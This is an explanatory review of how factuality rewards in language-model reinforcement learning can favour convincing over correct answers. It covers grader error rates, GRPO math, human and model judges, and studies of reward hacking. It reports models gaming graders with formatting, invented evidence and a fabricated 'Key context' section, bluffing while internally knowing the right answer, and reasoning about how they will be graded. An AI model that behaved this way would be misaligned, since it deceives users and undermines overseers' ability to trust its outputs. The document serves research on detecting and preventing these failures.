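# Factuality rewards that favor convincing the grader over being correct

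## What a factuality reward is and how a wrong answer can earn it

Large language models sometimes write false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. To make these rarer, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained (the policy) answers a question, a person or program (the grader) scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A factuality reward is a score for how true an answer appears to be. It cannot measure how true the answer is, because no grader has the full truth to compare it with.

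A model learns by imitating text in the earlier stages of training, but in reinforcement learning it learns only from a score. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks the method into four steps: sample several answers to a question, score each one, compare the scores, and update the model's weights so that the better-scoring answers become more probable. The paper likens the result to natural selection, with kinds of answer that score above the average spreading and kinds that score below it dying out. Being true helps an answer spread only as far as it raises the score. The update also can't favour an answer, whether true or persuasive but false, unless the model produces it in the samples.

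### Why facts are hard to score

Most of the recent success of reinforcement learning has come in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code and check its output. Even these checks are sometimes wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of them. Rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they accept only 86 to 93% of right ones, often because of formatting. For example, a checker that matches strings may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Software tests tend to have the opposite problem, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

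A short factual question with a single answer, such as the year of a treaty, is almost as easy to check as a sum if the correct answer is already on record. Most of what people ask a chatbot is harder to check. A biography may contain fifty claims, some of them vague and others missing from any source a checker could find. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026) that there is no consistent and precise way to verify an answer of this length. Human checkers are slow and expensive, while language models are fast but also hallucinate.

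### What each kind of grader can check

Human graders have background knowledge and common sense, so they will notice an answer that is absurd or irrelevant, but they also get tired and run out of time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The true reward is correctness, which careful experts without a time limit can approximate. The human reward is the judgment of an ordinary evaluator in a hurry, who may miss subtle errors and approve an answer because it is assertive, flattering or long. The training reward is an automatic substitute for the human reward, used because no developer can afford to have people score every answer in a training run.

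That substitute is usually a learned reward model, a network that developers train on people's past choices between answers. It scores answers quickly and without fatigue. But it learns only from those choices, so its scores reflect people's bias toward assertive prose as well as their knowledge, and it can't look anything up.

A judge is a language model instructed to grade answers. If the developer supplies a reference answer, which is treated as correct, the judge only has to decide whether the two answers agree. It can still pass an answer that is slightly wrong or fail a correct one that is phrased unusually. The reference may also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard programming test. A reference-free judge has only the question, the answer and what it learned in training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*,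 argues that such a judge scores plausibility instead of correctness. This seems too strong for facts the judge has learned well, but for other facts it has little besides plausibility to go on.

A retrieval check searches the web or a document collection and compares the answer with what it finds, usually after splitting the answer into single claims. It can catch a plausible but wrong date, which a judge working from memory often cannot. But it cannot check claims that the search results don't cover, and an answer can be bad even when every claim in it is supported. For example, Chen and colleagues imagine a model whose claims would all pass because it recites the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

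OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a language model with web access that checked answers to realistic ChatGPT prompts for factual errors. When people independently assessed the claims the grader had extracted, they agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That may well be right, but a quarter of the verdicts are still in dispute. OpenAI used this grader to evaluate finished models. If it were used as a training reward, it would make the same errors, and training would push the policy toward answers that benefit from them.

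Rule-based checkers and language-model judges also tend to err in different directions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report 10.4% false negatives (correct answers rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers accepted) for a rule-based checker. A language-model checker had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. The pattern has exceptions, and they attribute the direction of error more to what a checker tests and who built it than to its type. Still, a developer who moves from mathematics to open factual questions, and so from rules to judges, should expect more wrong answers to be accepted.

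### How one false acceptance changes the update

The algorithm that most of this research uses is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how good an answer ought to be. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and uses the group's average reward as the yardstick. The advantage of answer *i* is

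A(i) = (reward of answer i − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) gets the advantage of the whole answer, so a false aside in an accepted answer is rewarded as much as the true sentences around it.

Suppose a policy gives four answers to one question, one correct and three false. The grader accepts the correct answer and one false answer, and rejects the other two. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5.

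| Answer | Correct? | Grader's verdict | Reward | Advantage | Advantage under an error-free grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | accepts | 1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| B | no | accepts | 1 | +1 | −0.58 |
| C | no | rejects | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
| D | no | rejects | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

The update reinforces the false answer B as strongly as the true answer A. Some variants, including the one that Chen and colleagues use, leave out the division by the standard deviation, but A and B still get equal advantages of +0.5. With the division, the grader's mistake about B also lowers A's advantage from 1.73 to 1, because B's reward raises the group average. If the grader had accepted all four answers, every advantage would be zero and the policy would get no training signal from the group.

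The tie may not last over many updates. Answers that the policy samples more often are reinforced more often, and in the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, the correct answer that starts out most common eventually crowds out the other correct ones. Their result covers only correct answers, but correctness affects the update only through the reward. A falsehood that the grader always accepts should therefore behave like another correct answer, and should crowd out the correct ones if it starts out more common than any of them. Gupta and Joshi similarly describe GRPO as amplifying whatever the checker accepts.

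This is the simplest case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure, or while making that worse. The grader accepted a wrong answer and the algorithm reinforced it as designed, without the clever search for loopholes that the term suggests.

### The judge–truth gap

During training, the reward goes up whether a policy is becoming more accurate or just more acceptable to the grader. The only way to tell which is happening is to compare the share of answers the grader accepts with the share that are correct. The first share minus the second is the judge–truth gap.

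Its formula takes two lines. Correct answers enter the accepted pile unless the grader wrongly rejects them, and wrong answers enter it at the false positive rate:

share accepted = accuracy × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate.

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate − accuracy × false negative rate.

If a policy is right 20% of the time, and its grader accepts every correct answer and 90% of the wrong ones, then out of 100 answers, all 20 correct ones pass and so do 72 of the 80 wrong ones. The grader accepts 92% of the answers, which leaves a gap of 72 points between acceptance and accuracy. Zhou got a similar result after training a model on school mathematics against a reference-free judge. By the end, the judge accepted 94% of the model's answers, and 20% were correct.

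The gap is largest when the grader accepts every wrong answer and rejects no correct one. The formula then reduces to 1 − accuracy, because only wrong answers can add to the gap. A policy that is right 90% of the time can have a gap of at most 10 percentage points, while one that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 80. The potential gap is therefore largest on questions that this particular policy usually gets wrong, however hard the question set is considered to be.

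Low accuracy produces a large gap only if the grader also accepts many wrong answers. If accuracy is 20% and the grader accepts only 5% of wrong answers, the gap is at most 4 points. For factual questions, though, low accuracy and a high false positive rate probably occur together, because a reference-free judge often hasn't learned the obscure facts that the policy gets wrong either.

A small gap is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the two kinds of error offset each other. If half the answers are correct and the grader misjudges 30% of both the correct and the wrong ones, the gap is zero even though 30% of the rewards are wrong.

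### Random error, systematic error and deceit

The false positive rate in the formula describes the grader at one moment, and how it changes during training depends on which wrong answers the grader accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a grader's error random if, among answers that are equally correct or equally wrong, it is just as likely whatever the question and wording. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the question or the answer, such as a keyword or a format. A policy can learn to trigger only systematic errors, for example by including the keyword.

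Training can tolerate a lot of random error in the grader. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, whether a policy improves depends on the rate at which the grader accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the difference is positive, correct answers collect more reinforcement over many groups and accuracy still rises, but more slowly. At zero the policy drifts, and below zero it gets worse. Their experiments on Python programming showed the same boundary. By this analysis, a policy could still learn something from the poor grader in the worked example, which accepts 100% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, if the grader's errors were random. The theory does not always hold. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with randomly flipped rewards in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500 with the rewards of 40% of questions flipped, against 76% with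 clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the theory predicts only slower progress.

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic false positives by training small models on sums with long decimals, using an exact checker with one flaw planted at a time. With a clean checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy reached only 64.3%, and when the word was "python", it fell to 0.6%. The word also changed how the models answered. With "Certainly", they opened politely and mostly still did the sum properly, whereas with "python" they started writing code and making up its output, which earned full reward even though the answers were almost always wrong.

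The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict how much harm it would do. When a checker accepted near misses on both sides of the true value, the model's performance plateaued. A checker that accepted them on only one side accepted fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse results, apparently because it steadily pushed the model towards overestimates or underestimates. Systematically rejecting correct answers did less harm because the models found ways around it. For example, a Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese when the checker rejected every answer in English. These flaws were planted in arithmetic checkers, and a real factuality grader will have several subtler ones at once. Its counterpart of "python" might be a confident tone or a very exact date, which is harder to spot in a log than a keyword.

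The update reinforced answer B whether or not anything inside the model marked B as false, so none of this requires deceit. Wen and colleagues point out that developers don't have to intend it either, because ordinary training can make wrong answers more convincing simply by rewarding convincing answers. Calling an answer deceitful is a further claim about what the model represents internally while it gives the answer. OpenAI defines deception as a response to the user that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took, and notes that reinforcement learning can teach this too, when bluffing earns a high reward from a fallible grader.

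A wrong answer alone is not enough to show that a model is withholding the right one. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model on logic puzzles with a reward that credited one of the two verdicts even without a valid proof. In some runs, the model came to give that verdict on almost every puzzle, including those where it was false. A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before this training began, could still recover the right verdict. The model therefore still had the information but had stopped reporting it. That justifies the researchers' word "bluffing", though the probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model intends anything by withholding it.

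The other place to look is the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model sometimes reasons explicitly about how it will be graded, and that this became slightly more common during training, by an amount that varied between datasets. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" only when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. Another language model reads the reasoning to identify these cases, and OpenAI cautions that its judgment does not establish what caused the behaviour.

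## Grading with people or with models of their preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most familiar way to reward a language model, the policy trains against a reward model learned from people's judgments. A developer who wants factual answers has to choose who the judges are, what they see and how long they get. Judges can catch an invented quotation if they have the source text open, but if they see only the answer, they have to judge it by how it sounds.

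In September 2024, Wen and colleagues published the best-known experiment on how this kind of grading goes wrong. It used small models that are now old, and a later attempt to replicate it found serious problems in its setup.

### Training against human approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at looking right. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare people's approval with correctness.

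The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two answer choices per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy, a small open model called Llama-2-7B, had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, where each problem has 34 tests on average and a program counts as correct only if it passes them all.

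For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and pick the better one. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitated their evaluators. Because the evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, the rule gave a reward of 1 to programs that passed the two simplest APPS tests and 0 to all others. The evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with this check and 0.49 with actual correctness.

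People gave the final verdicts. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Approval rose after training in all three settings, but correctness barely changed.

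| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of QuALITY verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, model of Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare two wrong answers to the same question. In the first setting, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random (50%). The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. The evaluators also didn't slacken, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558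 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The evaluators' reasons for their verdicts help explain what changed. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the earlier inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the later ones fitted the answer. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because the invented passage "directly states" the point. The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up. It also stopped contradicting itself, whereas before training it might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other.

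The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full APPS set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set and failed the evaluator's first test.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correct answers and had people judge the answers to 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than in the main experiment. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. But on the reading task, the control reward ignored the model's argument, so training did not encourage the model to argue well for any answer, and its unconvincing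 arguments often left evaluators unsure.

### The replication attempt

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this study but ended up disputing it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but deny that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. Their critique appeared as a LessWrong post on 1 December 2025 and in the blog post track of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

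When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code on the reading task, the automatic reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions. The model that Wen and colleagues had started from already answered B 88.5% of the time. Chandna and colleagues looked for a reason and found that much of the text was missing.

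The code truncated the input, so the policy received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in about 86–88% of cases, where the policy could only guess and make the guess sound good.

The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, so a reader would probably take the omission for shorthand.

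Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup for the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, and switched to Llama-3.1-8B because Llama 2 can't process text that long. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The original policy had stayed at around 50%, which is chance on a two-way choice. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and the reward hacking disappeared.

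This result does not isolate the cause. To check how much the missing text mattered, the researchers put the shortened passages back and again withheld the full story from the reward model, while keeping the new model and prompts. Accuracy fell to little better than chance, as expected, but they report that reward hacking was still absent. That does not fit their summary that the hacking was "entirely due" to the missing information. The new model or the new prompts must have mattered too. The new prompts describe a check that marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the story word for word, which may have reduced the reward for inventing quotations.

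Some of the disagreement may also come from how reward hacking is defined. For this comparison, Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls while the reward rises. A run in which the reward rises and accuracy stays at chance would not count, although that is close to what Wen and colleagues found with human approval. Correctness rose in the control run, so if that run used the same shortened passages, the policy could still learn something from them.

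The critique has other limits, most of which its authors state. They repaired only one of the three settings, had no human evaluators, and call their empirical evidence partial. They think the other reading setting has the same flaws but did not rerun it. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may encourage dense code. In the LessWrong post, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

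### The original authors' reply

The LessWrong post also prints a reply from Wen and colleagues, which the conference version leaves out. They say they built the flaws into the reward models on purpose, to simulate flawed supervision. They still call the result unintended because they did not prompt the policy to deceive, fine-tune it on deception or explicitly reward deception. On the missing story, they argue that a person with little time can't check every answer against a long article either, and that earlier research on weak supervision used similar setups. On the shortened passages, they say popular training software commonly truncates text, and companies with less computing power than the largest labs may have to accept this.

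The reply is fair about intention, since reward hacking doesn't require any, but it is less convincing about realism. The hurried people in the experiment could search the passage for a quotation, while the reward model didn't have the passage. The defence of truncation explains how it comes about, but it doesn't change what the experiment can show. If the policy usually couldn't know the answer, the results can't show whether training would favour persuasion over truth when both are available. The original paper also presented its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, but most readers wouldn't consider it standard for a reward model to grade reading comprehension without the text.

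### What a grader without the evidence can reward

A narrower claim survives the dispute. A grader that sees only the question, the options and an argument can at best estimate how often arguments that read like this one are right. If invented evidence reads like real evidence, the two get the same score. The grader then accepts right and wrong answers at about the same rate, which causes accuracy to drift in the analysis by Rad and colleagues. Anything that makes an argument sound better still raises its score. The same applies to a person who doesn't have the source, and to a judge that has no reference answer and hasn't learned the relevant fact.

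The human result also still stands, at least for now. The evaluators had the passage, yet their false positive rate rose by about 24 points, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part. So training against a grader that lacks the evidence can probably produce arguments that also fool people who have the evidence but only three minutes to use it. The critique weakens the programming result least, and that result points to a related failure, in which the grader can see the whole program but runs only two easy tests on it.

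The study no longer supports the claim that RLHF teaches models to mislead people even when everyone has the information they need. Researchers have repaired the experiment in only one setting, and there the policy learned to be correct rather than to mislead.

### Evidence from newer models

A direct test would train a current model on people's approval of its factual answers, give everyone the evidence, and then have people judge the results under a time limit. The studies from 2025 and 2026 each cover only part of this.

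Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 participants in the UK. They trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's political opinion, had a language model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With two open Llama 3.1 models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The persuasive gain was smaller, averaging 0.63 points, for models that their developers had already tuned heavily, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

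These effects are much smaller than those in the 2024 experiment, and the method was gentler, because choosing among replies leaves the model unchanged. The goal was also persuasion, not factual accuracy. Still, the study helps explain how a preference for convincing answers could reduce accuracy. The chosen replies contained more checkable claims, and conversations with more claims persuaded people more. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, its accuracy fell but it did not become more persuasive. In this study, then, the falsehoods look more like a side effect of saying more than what persuaded people. A factuality grader who is impressed by detail could create the same pressure to say more.

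The effect on accuracy can be larger with actual reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models with a reward that depended only on how far a listener's belief moved. Against a stubborn listener, one model's fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. But the listener was another language model, so the result doesn't show that people would have believed the fabrications. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that evaluators' satisfaction, weasel words and unverified claims all increased after RLHF.

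People may accept plausible answers even from a model that was not trained to convince them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high school graduates judged answers to hard science and mathematics problems that they could not check. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer judged it correctly 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding a one-sided explanation raised accuracy only to 58.3%, and raised the share of answers accepted from 57.3% to 66.0%.

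Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade without informing, but their figures imply that acceptance rose more for correct answers (from 61% to 75%) than for wrong ones (from about 53% to 58%). Arguments both for and against the answer worked better, lowering acceptance of wrong answers to about 47% and raising acceptance of correct ones to 68%. Each group had only 25 people, so none of these differences is very reliable.

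### How well people grade facts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) provides the best measurements of how well people grade factuality. Paid raters, who could use the web, checked 1,918 sentences from real Gemini responses. Individual raters agreed with labels from more careful raters 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of about five raters agreed 80.6% of the time. A language model that searched the web agreed 87.7% of the time.

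People were still useful where the model's confidence was low. The researchers sampled the model's verdict 50 times and measured confidence by how often the samples agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of raters 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. A developer who can collect only a few human verdicts would therefore do better to use them on low-confidence sentences than to spread them evenly.

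Raters' performance also depended on what they were shown. Jain and colleagues tried nine ways of showing them parts of the model's work on the low-confidence sentences. Only one, showing the search results and quoted evidence without the model's reasoning or verdict, improved on individual raters' unaided score, raising it from 69.3% to 73.3%. When raters also saw the reasoning and verdict, they scored 84–86% if the model was right but did worse than unaided raters if it was wrong. Showing them opposing cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate" neither helped nor hurt, unlike the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested.

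In a fact-checking study from the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants consulted the evidence less often when the system also explained its verdict, although they went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed. This suggests showing human graders the sources without the model's assessment. The combined system of Jain and colleagues reached 91.3% with majority voting and evidence for the raters.

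Graders also need to find out when they are wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss science and logic questions with an assistant instructed to be always right or always wrong. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. People without this feedback were persuaded by the unreliable assistant 48% of the time and by the reliable one 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each person had only five conversations, so the study may understate what a professional rater could learn. The results still suggest mixing questions with known answers into the work and telling raters how they did on them.

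Asking raters to justify their choices is a weak safeguard, because a fluent justification is poor evidence that a label is right. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of answers, then secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked and asked why it was better. They missed 91% of 200 such swaps. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate". Real labelling doesn't involve secret swaps, so this result doesn't show how many labels are wrong.

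Wrong labels are also hard to notice once a reward model has learned from them. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels in a public dataset at random, the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by less than one percentage point. With half the labels flipped, the labels carried no information, and using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random. Yet the chosen answer's score still rose as the number of candidates grew, and scores depended more on answer length than before.

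Even a well-designed grading process needs to be measured again over time. In a later round of the DeepMind study, when the pool of raters had more practice, individuals reached 82.7% accuracy without help. The evidence display no longer improved their accuracy on the hard sentences, and showing them the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. All these figures come from ordinary Gemini responses, and the raters' accuracy could be much lower on answers from a policy trained on their verdicts.

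## Using a language model as the judge

A developer who uses a language model as the judge has to decide whether to give it a reference answer. The model being trained can learn to fool the judge either way, though the evidence suggests that a reference answer makes this harder.

### What a reference answer adds

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, collected people's verdicts on 1,200 answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and compared them with those of several language models acting as judges. They also recorded whether each judge could answer the questions itself. On questions that GPT-4o got wrong, its agreement with people was 0.21 without a reference answer, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Giving it a human expert's answer as the reference raised this to 0.67, while giving it its own answer raised it only to 0.24. The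 comparison somewhat favours the expert references, because the people giving the verdicts had them too.

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) covers 4,530 answers to questions about a type of solar cell, of which about 20% were correct. When given the reference answer, Qwen3-14B accepted 10.3% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.6% of the correct ones, so its grades put accuracy at 25.2%, about five points too high. Withholding the reference answer harmed grading far more than switching judges did.

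A judge with a reference answer tends to be too strict when it grades ordinary answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), such a judge wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. If those rates held during training, the judge would cause little trouble, since false rejections usually do less harm than systematic false acceptances. But they may not hold, because no policy had been trained to maximize that judge's score.

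A reference also helps only if the question has one right answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a reference improved grading on such questions but not on news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable. A judge given a good reference summary but not the article did no better than one given neither. Giving the judge both removed 82% of the precision it had gained from the article alone.

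A developer also can't assume that the judge will follow the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and tested whether judges still graded by the reference they were given. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. Judges often rejected answers that matched the new reference, apparently because they relied more on their own knowledge. A judge could also reject a correct answer this way if the reference is right but the judge's knowledge is out of date. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the same test, so this may be mostly a problem with older judges, although Lee and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation.

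### An exploit with the reference in view

In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) describes finding an exploit by accident while looking for a mixture of rewards that would teach models to abstain on unanswerable questions without making them worse at mathematics or factual questions. Su trained four small models on each of four mixtures, for a total of 16 GRPO runs. In 12 of these, some or all of the reward came from GPT-4o, which compared the policy's answers to factual questions from HotpotQA with the reference answers. Answers graded correct earned 1, and those graded incorrect or not attempted earned 0.

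Su also tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training, again with GPT-4o as the judge. Fifteen runs looked normal. In the remaining run, a Qwen3-4B model trained only on HotpotQA stayed at about 5% judged accuracy for some 400 steps, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more. Its judged accuracy on HotpotQA rose from about 30% to about 95% over the same period.

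Training on HotpotQA could hardly have taught the model the answers to unrelated questions, so Su checked whether its responses contained the reference answer, or at least the significant words in it. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, the judge accepted 5.3% of the untrained model's responses, and 8.0% contained the reference. At the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3%, but only 6.7% contained the reference. Acceptance rose about sixfold with no increase in matches, and about 40 of the roughly 47 accepted responses did not contain the reference. Su does not explain why acceptance on this sample was so much lower than the 95% on the training curve, but the later tests all use the fixed sample.

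Searching for the reference answer is a crude check. It misses correct answers that are worded differently, and it counts a response as correct if it mentions the right name but settles on another. But for the untrained model it mostly agreed with the judge, since only one of the eight or so responses the judge accepted lacked the reference. The check's flaws are therefore unlikely to explain 40 mismatches.

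Su next tested whether the judge was simply inconsistent by having GPT-4o grade the same SimpleQA responses five times. GPT-4o accepted 32–34% of them each time, and 95–97% of responses got the same verdict in all five rounds. The error was systematic, so a majority vote over repeated gradings would not have removed it.

On HotpotQA, 59% of responses now had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a section labelled "Key context" with invented background, compared with at most 13%. The responses were also longer and used more bold text and bullet points.

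To test whether presentation alone could sway the judge, Su had GPT-4o rewrite responses from several models in this style without changing the answers, then had the judge grade them again. Su repeated the test with GPT-5 doing the rewriting. The table shows the share of responses the judge accepted.

| Policy | Question set | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
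| Qwen3-4B before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Trained on a mixture of rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained on a mixture of rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Rewriting raised the scores of the ordinary models by 7 to 17 points. The HotpotQA-only model's score fell slightly in three of its four tests, which Su takes as a sign that its style was already close to the best for this judge. In the fourth test its score rose by 10 points, so it probably still had room to improve.

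The test doesn't fully separate style from content. GPT-4o and GPT-5 can answer many of the questions and may have corrected or added facts while rewriting, and Su does not report how many rewritten responses contained the reference. The invented "Key context" sections add false content as well as formatting. The evidence that presentation swayed the judge is good, but presentation may not account for the whole rise.

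Su then replaced the judge's long prompt, which came from OpenAI's SimpleQA test and included worked examples and rules for typing errors, hedged answers and rounded numbers. With the new five-line prompt, the judge only decides whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference. Su also lowered the judge's sampling temperature from 0.5 to 0, which makes its verdicts less random. Su has since trained many more models and has not seen the exploit again.

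The shorter prompt may have helped, but the evidence is weak. The old prompt failed in one of the 12 runs that used it as a reward. If every run had a 1 in 12 chance of failing, 20 more runs with the old prompt would have had about an 18% chance of producing no failures. Su also changed the prompt and temperature together, and does not report repeating the failed run with either judge.

### Why only one run found it

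Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a likely explanation for why an exploit appears in one run and not in others that use the same judge. A trick can spread only if the policy already uses it now and then and the judge accepts it. They call the product of these two rates the trick's exposure:

exposure = how often the policy produces the trick × the judge's false positive rate on it.

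Researchers trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO against seven judges, all of which had the reference answer. The tricks for fooling the judges were answers with no mathematics in them, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". One judge accepted "{" as correct on 63% of problems. The Qwen model hardly ever produced such answers by itself (19 times in 174,760 samples), so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of them.

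The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick to take over was the one with the highest exposure, while the trick that the judge accepted most readily came first in only six. Someone who tested only the judge would therefore have predicted the wrong trick in half of these runs.

All 12 runs used hard problems, which the policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts before training. GRPO's formula helps explain this. With eight answers per problem, of which the judge accepts a share *q*, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

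√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

An answer gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one the judge accepts, but 0.54 if it is one of six. On a problem that the policy nearly always gets wrong, the only accepted answer is often one that tricks the judge, so training reinforces it strongly.

Su's run fits this account. SimpleQA and HotpotQA are hard for a model of that size, and one would expect a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise if rewards slowly reinforced a rare style until it became common. But nobody measured how often each of Su's models used headings or invented context before training, so the explanation is a guess. Lyu and colleagues also used planted tricks, which are much cruder than a well-organised false answer.

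Their results suggest some caution about quick fixes and short trials. In four runs, they added a rule that rejected one known trick, and in at least three of these the policy then exploited another. Banning headings might likewise have only moved Su's policy to a different style. Their runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation in 300 steps, but exploitation by Su's policy rose sharply only at around step 400.

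### Training against a judge without a reference

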